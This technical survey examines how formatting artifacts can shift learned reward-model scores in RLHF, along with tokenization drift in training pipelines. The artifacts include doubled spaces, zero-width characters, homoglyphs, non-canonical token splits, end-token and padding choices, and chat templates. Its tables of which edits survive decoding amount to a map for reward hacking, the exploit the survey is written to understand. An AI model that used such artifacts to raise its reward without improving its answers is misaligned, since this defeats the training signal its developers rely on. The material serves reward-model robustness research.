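# Whitespace and tokenization artifacts as exploitable signals in learned reward models

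## Reward models, tokenizers and Unicode text

A reward model is trained to score responses, usually a language model's answers to prompts. Developers use the scores to train another model or to choose among its outputs. The reward model stands in for human raters, who could never grade every answer that a training run produces. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped to train ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, made reward models common.

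A reward model receives text as a list of tokens, which are often words or parts of words, each represented by a number. Some edits, such as doubling a space, adding an invisible character, or replacing a Latin letter with a similar Cyrillic one, change these numbers but change what a human rater sees either not at all or too little to matter. A formatting artifact is a feature of spacing, encoding or layout that has no bearing on quality but can still change a score. If an artifact raises the score, a model trained on that score can earn more reward without doing its task any better, which researchers call reward hacking.

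### How a reward model learns from pairs

Developers usually build a scalar reward model by adding a small linear layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the model's final internal state into one number, as Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This number, r(x, y), is the score for response y to prompt x. The state comes from the last token of the sequence, typically a special end-of-sequence token. Training and scoring both discard the outputs at every other position, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

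Annotators seldom supply the numbers themselves. They compare two responses to the same prompt and mark a winner, y_w, and a loser, y_l; sometimes a language model does the comparing for them. To get from comparisons to scores, developers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It gives each item i a hidden strength p_i above zero and sets the chance that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns that chance into

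P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training raises the probability of the choices that annotators actually made, which amounts to minimizing this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

When the two responses score the same, the winner's predicted chance of being preferred is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the winner scores two points higher, its chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, so pairs scored in the wrong order change the weights most.

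The loss depends only on the difference between scores. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, so a score of 4 means little alone and is not comparable with a 4 from another reward model. For the same reason, a small shift in one score matters most when two responses score closely. Adding half a point to one of two equally scored responses raises its predicted preference from 50% to 62%, and if a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several candidates, any positive shift breaks a tie.

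Lambert describes other kinds of reward model, including outcome reward models, which estimate at each token whether the answer will turn out correct, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. A judge, which is further from the scalar design, is a language model that gives its verdict in words or as a choice between labels. A well-known judge prompt, which Lambert reproduces, shows the model a question and two answers, asks for a short explanation, and then asks for a label that means the first answer, the second answer or a tie. Some systems skip the explanation and compare the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token. A judge that checks an answer against a reference solution is a verifier. Judges take in tokens as scalar models do, but their labels are discrete, so a small disturbance that would shift a scalar score by a few hundredths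 either changes a judge's label or leaves it the same.

### What reinforcement learning does with the score

The policy is the language model being trained to earn reward. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Maximizing the learned score alone can lead the policy to exploit the reward model's errors, so the standard objective subtracts a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty from the score. Training then maximizes the average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen reference model (often the policy as it stood before this stage), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the reference's. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the score usually arrives once,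 at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to each token as β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. A token that the policy has made a hundred times likelier therefore adds a penalty of about 4.6β each time it appears. Most RLHF implementations used such a penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert, though *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large recent runs that trained without one, at least one of which used rule-based rewards instead of a learned model. The same paper calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can move toward a flawed reward but doesn't fix the reward.

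### Characters, code points and bytes

Computers store text as numbers, and nearly all modern text uses the numbers assigned by the Unicode Standard. Each number is called a code point and is written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal value. *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard published by the Unicode Consortium, gives the available range as 1,114,112 code points. The standard assigns numbers to characters and leaves their shapes to fonts. Letters from different scripts therefore get different code points even when they look alike, as Latin e and Cyrillic е do in most fonts. Such look-alike characters are called homoglyphs.

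The same visible letter can be encoded in two ways. For example, "ä" can be a single code point or a plain "a" followed by a combining mark. Unicode also has several kinds of space, including the no-break space and the fixed-width figure space, and invisible format characters that affect the text around them, for instance by allowing a line to break. The duplicates mostly exist so that text can be converted to older encodings and back without loss, and some scripts need the invisible characters. Software can rewrite text into one standard form before tokenizing it, a step called normalization, but not every tokenizer does.

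UTF-8 stores each code point as one to four bytes. Basic Latin, Cyrillic, Greek, Arabic and Hebrew letters take one or two bytes, and Chinese, Devanagari and Thai characters generally take three (*Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, 2026). The table lists the bytes for some characters relevant to this section.

| Character | Code point | UTF-8 bytes (hexadecimal) | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
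| Latin e | U+0065 | 65 | e |
| Cyrillic е | U+0435 | D0 B5 | the same shape in most fonts |
| Ordinary space | U+0020 | 20 | a gap |
| No-break space | U+00A0 | C2 A0 | usually the same gap |
| Zero-width space | U+200B | E2 80 8B | nothing |

### From bytes to tokens

A tokenizer consists of a vocabulary of byte sequences and a function that maps any text to a sequence of items from that vocabulary (*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, 2025). Most current language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build both. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how BPE starts with a large body of text split into single bytes, which form the initial vocabulary. The algorithm then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token and adds it to the vocabulary. To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order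 it learned them. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several. An unusual character may be encoded as its separate bytes, but every character can be encoded because every byte is in the vocabulary.

Before any merging, a fixed rule cuts the text into chunks, typically around spaces and punctuation, and merges cannot cross these cuts. *TokEval* (2026) compares several such rules. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "cat" at the start of a line and "cat" in mid-sentence are separate vocabulary entries with different IDs.

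The tokenization procedure is deterministic, so the same string always gives the same tokens. But different token sequences can decode to the same string, because the pieces that went into a merge stay in the vocabulary. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has a token for "The" and also tokens for "T" and "he", so the one-token and two-token sequences both decode to "The".

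A string of n bytes can be split into tokens in at most 2^(n−1) ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between bytes either is a token boundary or is not. "The" therefore has at most four tokenizations. The vocabulary rules out many of the possible splits in a longer text, but the number still grows exponentially with length. *LangMAP* (2026) defines the tokenizations of a string s as all token sequences v for which g(v) = s, where g is the function that joins tokens back into text. The sequence the tokenizer itself produces is the canonical tokenization, and all others are non-canonical. Character-level tokenization, which makes each symbol its own token, is one extreme. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tests models on it and on random samples from the set of tokenizations.

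Language models assign different probabilities to the token sequences that encode the same text. According to *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024), the canonical sequence is in practice the most likely, and its probability is very close to the total for all of them. A policy can still produce "T" and then "he", which would become "The" if the finished text were re-encoded.

### Three kinds of change

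Edits that can reach a reward model without altering what an answer says fall into three groups.

**Extra spaces, invisible characters and homoglyphs** (different characters that look alike) change the stored text but leave it looking the same, or nearly so. A program that compares the two versions byte by byte will find the change. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a robustness test for reward models, puts spaces around punctuation, so that "Dolphin and shark." becomes "Dolphin and shark ." Another of its tests swaps letters for homoglyphs. Added spaces are a borderline case, because a careful reader can see them and they sometimes carry meaning. For example, an extra space at the start of a line of Python can break the program.

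The same characters can be split into different tokens, as in the "T" and "he" case. The two versions are byte-for-byte identical as text, so inspecting the text can't distinguish them. The difference exists only in the token numbers, and it reaches a reward model only if those numbers are passed to it directly.

**Changed template or special tokens.** A reward model scores a prompt and a response joined by a template that marks who is speaking. The markers are often special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural role and no linguistic content. Templates differ between models. Of the three reward models listed in *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), one wraps each turn in header tokens, one uses the plain words "Human" and "Assistant", and one encloses the prompt in instruction tags. Some special tokens have no written form.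 The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) explains that this is true of token number 2, which should begin every conversation with Google's Gemma models, so a transcript looks the same with or without it.

Changing a template's wording is a related case and can have a large effect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) scored the same test items under two instruction templates, and on one split the accuracy of five reward models rose from a range of 0.417–0.585 to 0.693–0.787. But the second template included an instruction that matched the task. A person would notice that difference and might well answer differently because of it, so the result provides little evidence about special tokens.

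### Blank answers and gibberish

All three groups assume that the response contains a real answer. A reward model should be invariant to an edit that leaves this answer intact, giving the same score, or at least the same ranking, before and after. Wu and colleagues mostly test the ranking, because an edit such as wrapping a response in quotation marks might fairly count as worse style and earn a lower score, but making the same edit to both responses should not change which one ranks higher.

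Blank or single-symbol answers need a different standard, because they contain no good answer whose score should be preserved, and the reward model's error is to give them credit. Scalar reward models return a number for any input, even an empty one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used this to score every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as a complete reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were about 256,000 candidate tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3, including whitespace variations and control tokens as well as ordinary words.

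Lambert reports that when a policy is optimized too heavily against its reward model, the output can fill with repeated text, sudden switches of language or excessive special characters. The reward model is overrating bad text here too, but anyone who reads a few samples will notice this gibberish, unlike a zero-width space in the middle of a good answer.

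## How a space or hidden character changes a reward score

Suppose a user asks when a café opens and a policy answers "The café opens at nine." A scalar reward model scores that answer in a fixed series of steps. Software may first normalize the text. The tokenizer then splits it into chunks and converts each chunk to a token ID. The model looks up a vector for each ID, its attention layers combine the vectors, and a linear layer converts the state at the last token into a single number, the score.

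An edit that a reader would ignore can disappear before it reaches the network, for instance if normalization undoes it. If the edit changes the token IDs, the network receives a different input, and no later step is designed to restore the original. The steps that turn text into vectors follow fixed rules, so anyone can work out by hand how an edit changes their output. Its effect inside the attention layers is much harder to determine.

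### Four edits, byte by byte

The answer's 23 characters take up 24 bytes in UTF-8 because é needs two. The tokenizer for Meta's Llama 2 models doesn't normalize text, according to Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation page. If a byte-level BPE tokenizer also skips normalization, and its vocabulary contains each word of the answer together with the space before it, the answer becomes six tokens: "The", " café", " opens", " at", " nine" and ".". The table shows what four small edits do to the answer.

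| Edit | Bytes before | Bytes after | Length of answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 24 bytes | 6 |
| Doubled space before "at" | 20 | 20 20 | 25 bytes | 7 |
| Zero-width space inside "opens" | 6E 73 | 6E E2 80 8B 73 | 27 bytes | 8 to 10 |
| é written as e plus an accent | C3 A9 | 65 CC 81 | 25 bytes | 7 or 8 |
| Cyrillic е at the end of "nine" | 65 | D0 B5 | 25 bytes | 7 or more |

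The doubled space changes the token sequence the least. If the splitting rule leaves the last space of a run attached to the next word, " at" stays as it was and the sequence gains one ordinary space token. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokenizer affects language models, lists four ways to treat whitespace. A tokenizer can collapse each run into a single space, learn tokens for runs from its training text, use ready-made tokens for runs of various lengths, or give every whitespace character its own token. Collapsing removes the edit before the model receives it, but it also removes indentation from code.

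A zero-width space inside a word splits the word into separate tokens. The tokenizer cannot merge across the character's bytes (E2 80 8B), so the common token " opens" becomes " open", the hidden character and "s". The hidden character may be encoded as one token or as three, one for each byte.

How the accent is tokenized depends on whether the splitting rule counts a combining mark as part of a word. If it doesn't, the tokenizer produces " cafe" followed by one or two tokens for the accent's bytes, CC 81. The unaccented " cafe" could easily be more common in English text than " café". If so, the separate accent is the only unusual part of the new sequence.

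Cyrillic е is one of the most common letters in Russian, and a multilingual vocabulary will normally contain it as a single token. But merges learned from ordinary text almost never join Latin and Cyrillic letters, so " ninе" spelled with a Cyrillic е splits into something like " nin" and "е". Both tokens may be well trained, but they almost never appear side by side in training text.

With this tokenizer, all four edits lengthen the sequence, and all except the doubled space are likely to add tokens that are rare in English training text. Normalizing to composed characters would reverse only the accent edit.

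### Why "word" and " word" are different tokens

Almost every word in English text follows a space. A separate token for each space would take the example from six tokens to ten, so most tokenizers store the space as the first character of the word, as *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) describes. Any word that can also appear without a space then needs a second vocabulary entry. *Say Anything but This* (2026), which traces some reasoning errors to tokenizers, points out that the two entries have different internal representations.

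The same design causes problems when text ends in a space. Training text contains "I" followed by " like", but a trailing space gives the model "I" followed by a lone space token, a pattern it has rarely been trained on. In an example from *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), a language model completes a proverb correctly but fails when the prompt ends in a space. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) reports that the end of any prompt forces a token boundary, which biases the model's prediction, and that the problem is common in languages that do not reliably put spaces between words.

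These two papers measured next-token prediction, so they provide only indirect evidence about scores. But a reward model starts out as a next-token predictor, and people who build reward models guard against the problem. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They ended their prompts with the label "TL;DR:" and no space after it, and started every summary with a space, which gives the first word its usual token.

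### Characters missing from the vocabulary

A byte-level tokenizer can encode any character, and so can the Llama 2 tokenizer, which falls back to bytes when it has no token for a character. In both cases, the model receives a hidden or substituted character as one or more distinct tokens.

Older tokenizer designs can lose a hidden character. WordPiece, used in Google's BERT models, splits each word into the longest vocabulary pieces it can find. In its usual form, it replaces the entire word with a single "unknown" token if any character in the word has no piece. Unigram tokenizers choose the most probable way to divide the text into vocabulary pieces. They normally mark only the missing character as unknown and keep the rest of the word, though some can encode the character as bytes instead.

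If the last letter of "nine" in "The café opens at nine." were a Cyrillic letter missing from the vocabulary, WordPiece would replace the whole word with an unknown token. The opening time would be lost, so a low score would be fair for the remaining text. Unigram would replace only the Cyrillic letter and keep "nin". Different missing characters also become indistinguishable when they map to the same unknown token, so a policy would have fewer variations to exploit. Byte-level tokenizers avoid this loss of content, but they give every invisible variation its own token sequence and possibly its own score.

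### Embeddings and rarely trained tokens

Each token number selects a row from a table of vectors, called embeddings. In a model the size of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each, according to Hugging Face's *LLaMA*. Token numbers don't encode meaning, so a model has to learn from data that "love" and " love" are the same word.

A reward model can score a word differently with and without a leading space because the two versions have separate embeddings, but it often learns to score common words nearly the same either way. When Christian and colleagues scored single tokens as complete answers, a small reward model built on Gemma 2 gave 4.344 to one version of "love" and 4.312 to the other. It gave the two versions of "Love" identical scores. All of this model's published scores above 4 are multiples of 1/32, as they would be if the model computed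 in a common 16-bit format, so the gap between the two versions of "love" is the smallest nonzero gap possible.

Rare tokens are more of a problem because a model learns a token's embedding mainly from passages that contain the token, and some vocabulary entries hardly occur at all. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model and on a smaller set of text, so the vocabulary can include strings that are almost absent from the model's training data. The paper found such tokens by inspecting embedding weights, and notes that they can cause a model to hallucinate or produce garbled output. BPE can also leave rarely used fragments in the vocabulary. For example, one tokenizer builds "rastructure" as a step towards "Infrastructure" and keeps it, although it seldom appears by itself.

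These "glitch tokens" persist in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) show a model that describes an icon library when asked about "fort awesome" and a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token. They tested whether models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these three tasks on 22,026 tokens (17.17%), and Qwen3.8-27B did so on 29,451 (11.86%). Those figures overstate the number of badly trained tokens, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it otherwise handles well.

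Their repair method is stronger evidence that the tokens themselves cause the failures, because it changes only the tokens. It replaces a glitch token with other tokens that decode to exactly the same bytes, so the text and the model's weights stay the same. Across ten models, this fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average.

It is less clear that a zero-width space counts as badly trained. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hid invisible characters in documents to detect whether anyone had fine-tuned a model on them. The characters survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, including those behind C4 and FineWeb, and ten tokenizers recognized them, so language models may have been trained on some invisible characters. In the main experiments, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral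 models learned to reproduce hidden sequences made of four-character clusters. Isolated characters had worked poorly in preliminary tests, and Li and colleagues suggest that a model may treat very short clusters as noise. One stray zero-width space might therefore have less effect on a reward score than a repeated pattern, though this is an extrapolation, because none of these models was producing scores.

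There is some direct evidence that word frequency affects reward model scores. Christian and colleagues compared the scores of one-word answers with how often each word occurs in English. More common words scored higher in all ten reward models when the question asked for the best thing ever, and in seven of ten when it asked for the worst. Because positive words are more common in general, the researchers also controlled for sentiment. The effect then remained significant in two of the ten models for "best" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the preference for common words comes from the underlying language model. If this preference extends to word fragments inside longer answers, replacing a common token with rare ones would tend to lower the score, but they did not test that.

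### From the edit to the last token

Attention in these models is causal, so the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. Changing " nine" doesn't affect the states for "The café opens at" but can change every state from " nine" onward. The last token can draw on the whole response, which is why *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a paper on scoring several responses in one pass, takes its summary of each response from that token. A hidden character in the first word can therefore affect the score too. An extra token also shifts every later token by one position, so even an ordinary space token affects more than its own position.

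*Reward Auditor* (2025) writes the last step as r = W · h, where h is the state at the final end-of-sequence token and W is the set of weights in the linear layer. If an edit changes the state from h to h′, the score changes by

Δr = W · (h′ − h).

An edit changes the score only if it moves the state along the direction of W. Suppose the state has two numbers and the weights are (0.5, −0.2). An edit that shifts the state by (0.2, 0.5) changes the score by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, while a shift of the same size, (0.2, −0.5), adds 0.2. A large shift can therefore leave the score unchanged, while a small one can raise or lower it. Whether an edit helps a policy get a higher score depends on the direction of the shift, which can't be determined from the tokens alone.

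None of the works discussed here traced a hidden character through the layers of a reward model, so any explanation of why h moves as it does is an inference from other findings. One plausible explanation is that broken-up words resemble spelling mistakes. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned language models text split into random non-canonical tokens. The best model kept 93.4% of its usual performance, and further experiments suggested that models recover the meaning of such text but process it as if it were misspelled. Annotators tend to prefer answers without typos, so a reward model that processed text the same way might mark down " nin" plus "е" as a typo.

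Zheng's result also suggests that the damage should be limited, since a network that recovers most of the meaning should recover most of the score. Consistent with this, visible spaces around punctuation lowered ranking accuracy by only about one or two percentage points for each of ten reward models and judges in tests by Wu and colleagues.

### End tokens, padding and templates

The score comes from a single position, so the choice of position matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues printed the output of a one-billion-parameter reward model at each token of a summary ending in "leave me alone?". The output was −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Only the last figure is the reward, so software that read one token too early would report 0.24 instead of 0.65. For every policy and reward model they examined, the output was almost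 always negative at tokens other than the end token.

The earlier outputs are noisy because standard training never corrects them. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* measured this noise in a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The model picked the better response 92.6% of the time from its final output, but only 51.1% of the time from its output halfway through each response, barely better than chance. A version trained to give useful outputs throughout reached 84.7% at the halfway point, so the first half of a response contained most of the information needed to choose. The standard model's output typically jumped by about three points from one token to the next (a mean squared change of 9.18). In Qwen3 32B, a much larger model, the typical jump was about one point.

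Several settings determine which token the score comes from. According to Hugging Face, the Llama 2 tokenizer by default adds a special token at the start of a text but not at the end. If neither the template nor the training code adds an end token, the score for the café answer comes from the full stop.

Padding can have the same effect. Models process answers in batches, and software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. The classifier in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many reward models use, reads the last non-padding token in each row. If no padding token is set, it reads the last position in the row, even if that is padding. The original Llama models had no padding token, so developers must add one or reuse another. Mintlify's *reward trainer*, a copy of the documentation for a popular training library called TRL, lists the end token as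 the fallback. In *When training Llama for sequence classification*, a user on Hugging Face's forum pointed out that if the end token doubles as padding, the classifier skips it and reads the token before.

A trailing newline matters more if the classifier skips the end token. When the classifier reads a proper end token, it scores "nine." and "nine." plus a newline from the same kind of token, and the newline can influence the score only through attention. When it skips the end token, it reads the first answer at the full stop and the second at the newline, or at a single token that combines the two. A model trained mostly on answers that end in punctuation would have had little practice at scoring from either of those tokens. This follows from the documented rules, but they don't show how far it moves real scores. Huang and colleagues recommend a dedicated padding token for another reason.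 If the padding and end tokens are the same, training software ignores the end token and the policy never learns to stop.

A bug in the code can produce the wrong score even when the settings are correct. An older rule in the Transformers library found the last token by counting the tokens that weren't padding and subtracting one. Without the prompt, the café answer has six tokens plus an end token. In a row of ten with padding on the right, these seven tokens occupy positions 0 to 6, and the rule correctly picks position 6. With padding on the left, they occupy positions 3 to 9 and position 6 is " at", so the score is based only on "The café opens at". In a left-padded row of eight, the rule would pick the full stop instead. The same answer could therefore get different scores depending on the length of the other answers in its batch.

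*Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models* (Rocketknight1, 2025) corrected the rule for most of the library. The classifier for the biomedical model BioGPT kept the old rule until a later fix, *Fix left-padding token selection in BioGptForSequenceClassification* (Sun), which described the classifier's earlier outputs as "silently wrong". Neither fix mentions reward models, but the faulty rule was in the type of classifier that TRL loads to train one.

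The chat template determines what surrounds the answer and usually which token the score is read from. Many templates end each turn with a special marker, and some add a newline after it, which makes the newline the final token. Joining the template and the answer can also change tokens inside the answer. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports that tokenizing sentences one at a time and concatenating the results doesn't always give the same tokens as tokenizing the full text. Similarly, the tokens where the template meets the answer can depend on whether the code tokenizes the two together.

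## Which changes survive between the policy and the reward model

In many training systems, software decodes the policy's token IDs into text, and the reward model's tokenizer then encodes that text into new token IDs. Models from different families have different vocabularies, so text is often the only format the two models share.

Hugging Face's TRL library includes a trainer for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The trainer joins each prompt and response into one string, using the reward model's own chat template if the data is a conversation, and then encodes that string with the reward model's tokenizer.

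The reward model receives T(g(v)), where v is the policy's token sequence, g(v) is the text it decodes to, and T is the reward model's tokenizer. Any two token sequences that decode to the same text therefore give the reward model the same input and get the same score.

If the policy generates the first word of "The café opens at nine." as the tokens "T" and "he" instead of "The", decoding removes the split before the reward model scores the text. An extra space or a zero-width space survives decoding because it is part of the text.

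| What the policy writes | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|
| "T" and then "he" | "The", tokenized as usual |
| Two spaces before "at" | Two spaces |
| A zero-width space inside "opens" | The zero-width space |
| A space before the full stop | The space, unless the decoder tidies it away |
| A special token in mid-answer | Nothing, if the decoder drops special tokens |
| A special token's name, spelled out in ordinary tokens | Possibly the special token itself |
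| A tool call with no spaces in it | The call with the template's spacing |

The last four rows depend on the software in between.

### When decoding changes more, or less, than expected

Some systems pass token IDs directly to the reward. TRL gives custom reward functions the policy's token IDs as well as the text. A toy example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation gives one point per token, so " blue." scores 2 and " in the sky." scores 4. Under that reward, splitting "The" into "T" and "he" would add one point without changing the text. A scalar reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary could also take the IDs directly, so an unusual split would change its input embeddings. Passing IDs without converting them to text also allows attacks that remap tokens between the two models.

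Decoders can alter the text too. Some delete the space before a full stop or comma, which would undo the punctuation edit that Wu and colleagues tested. Dong and Qin had to turn off this clean-up to check that two token sequences decoded to exactly the same string. Many decoders can also omit special tokens, which keeps a stray marker in the policy's answer from reaching the reward model. If a length limit cuts a response in the middle of a multi-byte character, the leftover bytes decode to a generic replacement symbol, whatever they were.

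Re-encoding can also create a special token. Dong and Qin found three responses from a Llama model that spelled out the name of a special token in ordinary tokens. When the text was re-encoded, the tokenizer converted the name into the special token itself. A reward model would then receive a conversation boundary marker where the policy had written only ordinary text. Dong and Qin did not test whether this changes the reward model's score.

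Tool calls lose their original spacing most easily. The software around an agent, a model that calls tools over several turns, usually parses each call into a structured object and later writes it back out as text. In an example from LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), the policy writes a call in compact JSON, and the chat template adds a space after every comma and colon. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some handlers also repair invalid syntax. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases of a rewritten tool call, and the text changed in all nine. TRL's reward models receive an agent's parsed messages, so they would score the template's spacing in a tool call rather than the policy's.

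### Training on tokens the policy did not sample

The trainer needs tokens for a different purpose. In a simple policy-gradient method, it gives each response an advantage A, which measures how far the response's reward is above or below the average for that prompt. It then changes the weights to increase

A × Σ log π(v_t | x, v_1, …, v_(t−1)),

where the sum covers every token in the response. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely. A trainer that kept only the text has to encode it again, and the sum may then cover tokens that the policy never chose. If the policy sampled "T" and "he", the trainer adjusts the probability of "The".

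The name "retokenization drift" comes from *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post from the vLLM project, which develops a program for running language models. In the post's example, a policy generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the trainer later encodes it as "HAV" and "ING". Agents are especially prone to drift because their software usually calls the model through an interface that historically returned only text. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* documentation lists re-tokenization first among three causes of mismatch between the probabilities computed during generation and during training.

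Drift distorts the update because the trainer credits the reward to the wrong tokens, but it is not an exploit of the reward model. A reward model that reads text gives both tokenizations the same score, so the policy gains nothing by preferring one.

vLLM connects drift with unstable training, and Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes occasional spikes in the loss, but neither reports a controlled measurement.

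### How far a change of tokens moves an update

Dong and Qin measured how much a training update changes when the tokens change. They started from one checkpoint of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, and computed two updates on the same batch of eight responses. The first used the tokens as sampled, and the second split selected tokens in two, such as "The" into "T" and "he". The text, rewards and advantages were identical. A simple program checked the sums, so no learned reward model was involved.

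They expressed the distance between the two updates relative to their average length:

c = ‖ΔW_sampled − ΔW_split‖ / ½(‖ΔW_sampled‖ + ‖ΔW_split‖),

where ΔW is the change in the trained weights. For comparison, they computed the same quantity between the first update and an update on a different batch from the same task. The ratio R is the average c for splitting tokens divided by the average c for changing batches. An R of 1 means that splitting tokens moved the update as far as switching to different data.

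Splitting one random token per response, or about one token in 25, gave R = 0.556. That is a large shift, because updates from different batches already had little in common, with an angle of about 72 degrees between them. The updates with and without the split were nearly equal in length, so an R of 0.556 corresponds to an angle of a little under 40 degrees.

The ratio R rose to 0.945 when about a third of the tokens were split, and it increased with the share of split tokens in all four models tested. Position also mattered. Splitting the first token that could be split gave 0.715 and splitting the last gave 0.433, although the tokens themselves also differed. Part of the effect came from the optimizer, which can exaggerate small changes, but R was still 0.426 for the raw gradient. The shifts also partly shared a direction across batches, so they could add up over training instead of cancelling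 out. Dong and Qin measured this shared direction only between batches at the same checkpoint.

Trainers often correct a mismatch by reweighting each token by how likely it was under each set of probabilities. According to vLLM, this can't correct drift, because the two sides no longer have the same tokens to compare. Dong and Qin prove a related result for a simplified policy that stores its probabilities in tables.

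- If each string is one token, the update shifts the other three strings by different amounts unless they are equally likely, so the ratio of ba to bb changes.
- If each letter is one token, the update changes only the choice of first letter and the choice that follows a. It leaves the choice after b alone, so the ratio of ba to bb stays fixed.

If ba and bb have different probabilities, the two updates can agree only when both are zero, whatever the weighting. The proof doesn't apply directly to a neural network because the network shares parameters between these choices.

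### How often re-encoding changes tokens

These experiments split far more tokens than re-encoding normally changes. To see what a text-only pipeline would do, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings, decoded them and encoded them again. Qwen2.5-0.5B had the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where 5.2% of its responses came back with different tokens when the prompt used a chat template and 4.1% did without one. The rate never exceeded 0.39% for the other three models in any setting, or for any of the four on addition.

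Even an affected response differed in only 2.6 tokens on average. In every setting, re-encoding changed at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens, compared with 3% in the mildest splitting experiment. Re-encoding also mostly reduced the number of tokens, whereas splitting increases it. Of 274 stretches of changed tokens, 201 had fewer tokens after re-encoding and only 8 had more. R = 0.556 therefore shows how sensitive an update is, but is little guide to the damage that drift does in a typical run.

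A longer experiment on final accuracy was inconclusive. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. In each pair, one model was trained on the sampled tokens and the other with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens was more accurate in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the true average could be zero.

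Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis dropped two of the 18 pairs and put the lead at 2.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. But it dropped pairs in which the model trained on sampled tokens had scored poorly, which favours that model, and Dong and Qin present the result for all 18 pairs first. Chance also had a large influence, since the gap in accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.9 points when both models in a pair trained on unsplit tokens and only the order of the data differed. Even if the lead is real, it comes from changing more than a hundred times as many tokens as re-encoding changed in the audit.

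### Carrying the token IDs through

Many training systems now avoid drift by keeping the policy's original token IDs, a practice called token-in, token-out. Hugging Face states the rule as "never re-encode tokens you've decoded." The software still decodes each response to check for tool calls, but it stores the sampled IDs in a running list and trains on those. When a tool returns a result, the software tokenizes only the new message and adds its IDs to the end of the list.

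The software finds the tokens that a tool's message adds by applying the chat template twice, with and without the message, and keeping the difference. This works only if adding a message leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 passed. Qwen3 needed a one-line change to its template.

Other systems adapt the idea to software that handles only text. vLLM added an option to return token IDs alongside the usual text. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) uses token IDs throughout training, and *Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) places a proxy between an unmodified agent program and the model to record what the model sampled. Miles, a training framework that LMSYS describes, checks its stored tokens by decoding them and comparing the text with a fresh rendering of the conversation. The check accepts the same characters split into different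 tokens, but logs a changed space in the policy's own messages as a non-critical mismatch.

Keeping the token IDs doesn't help if the agent rewrites its history, for example by replacing old turns with a summary. The later responses then follow a prompt that the policy never produced as one continuous sequence. Hugging Face works around this by treating everything up to the last rewrite as a fixed prompt and training only on what follows. This can leave a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands.

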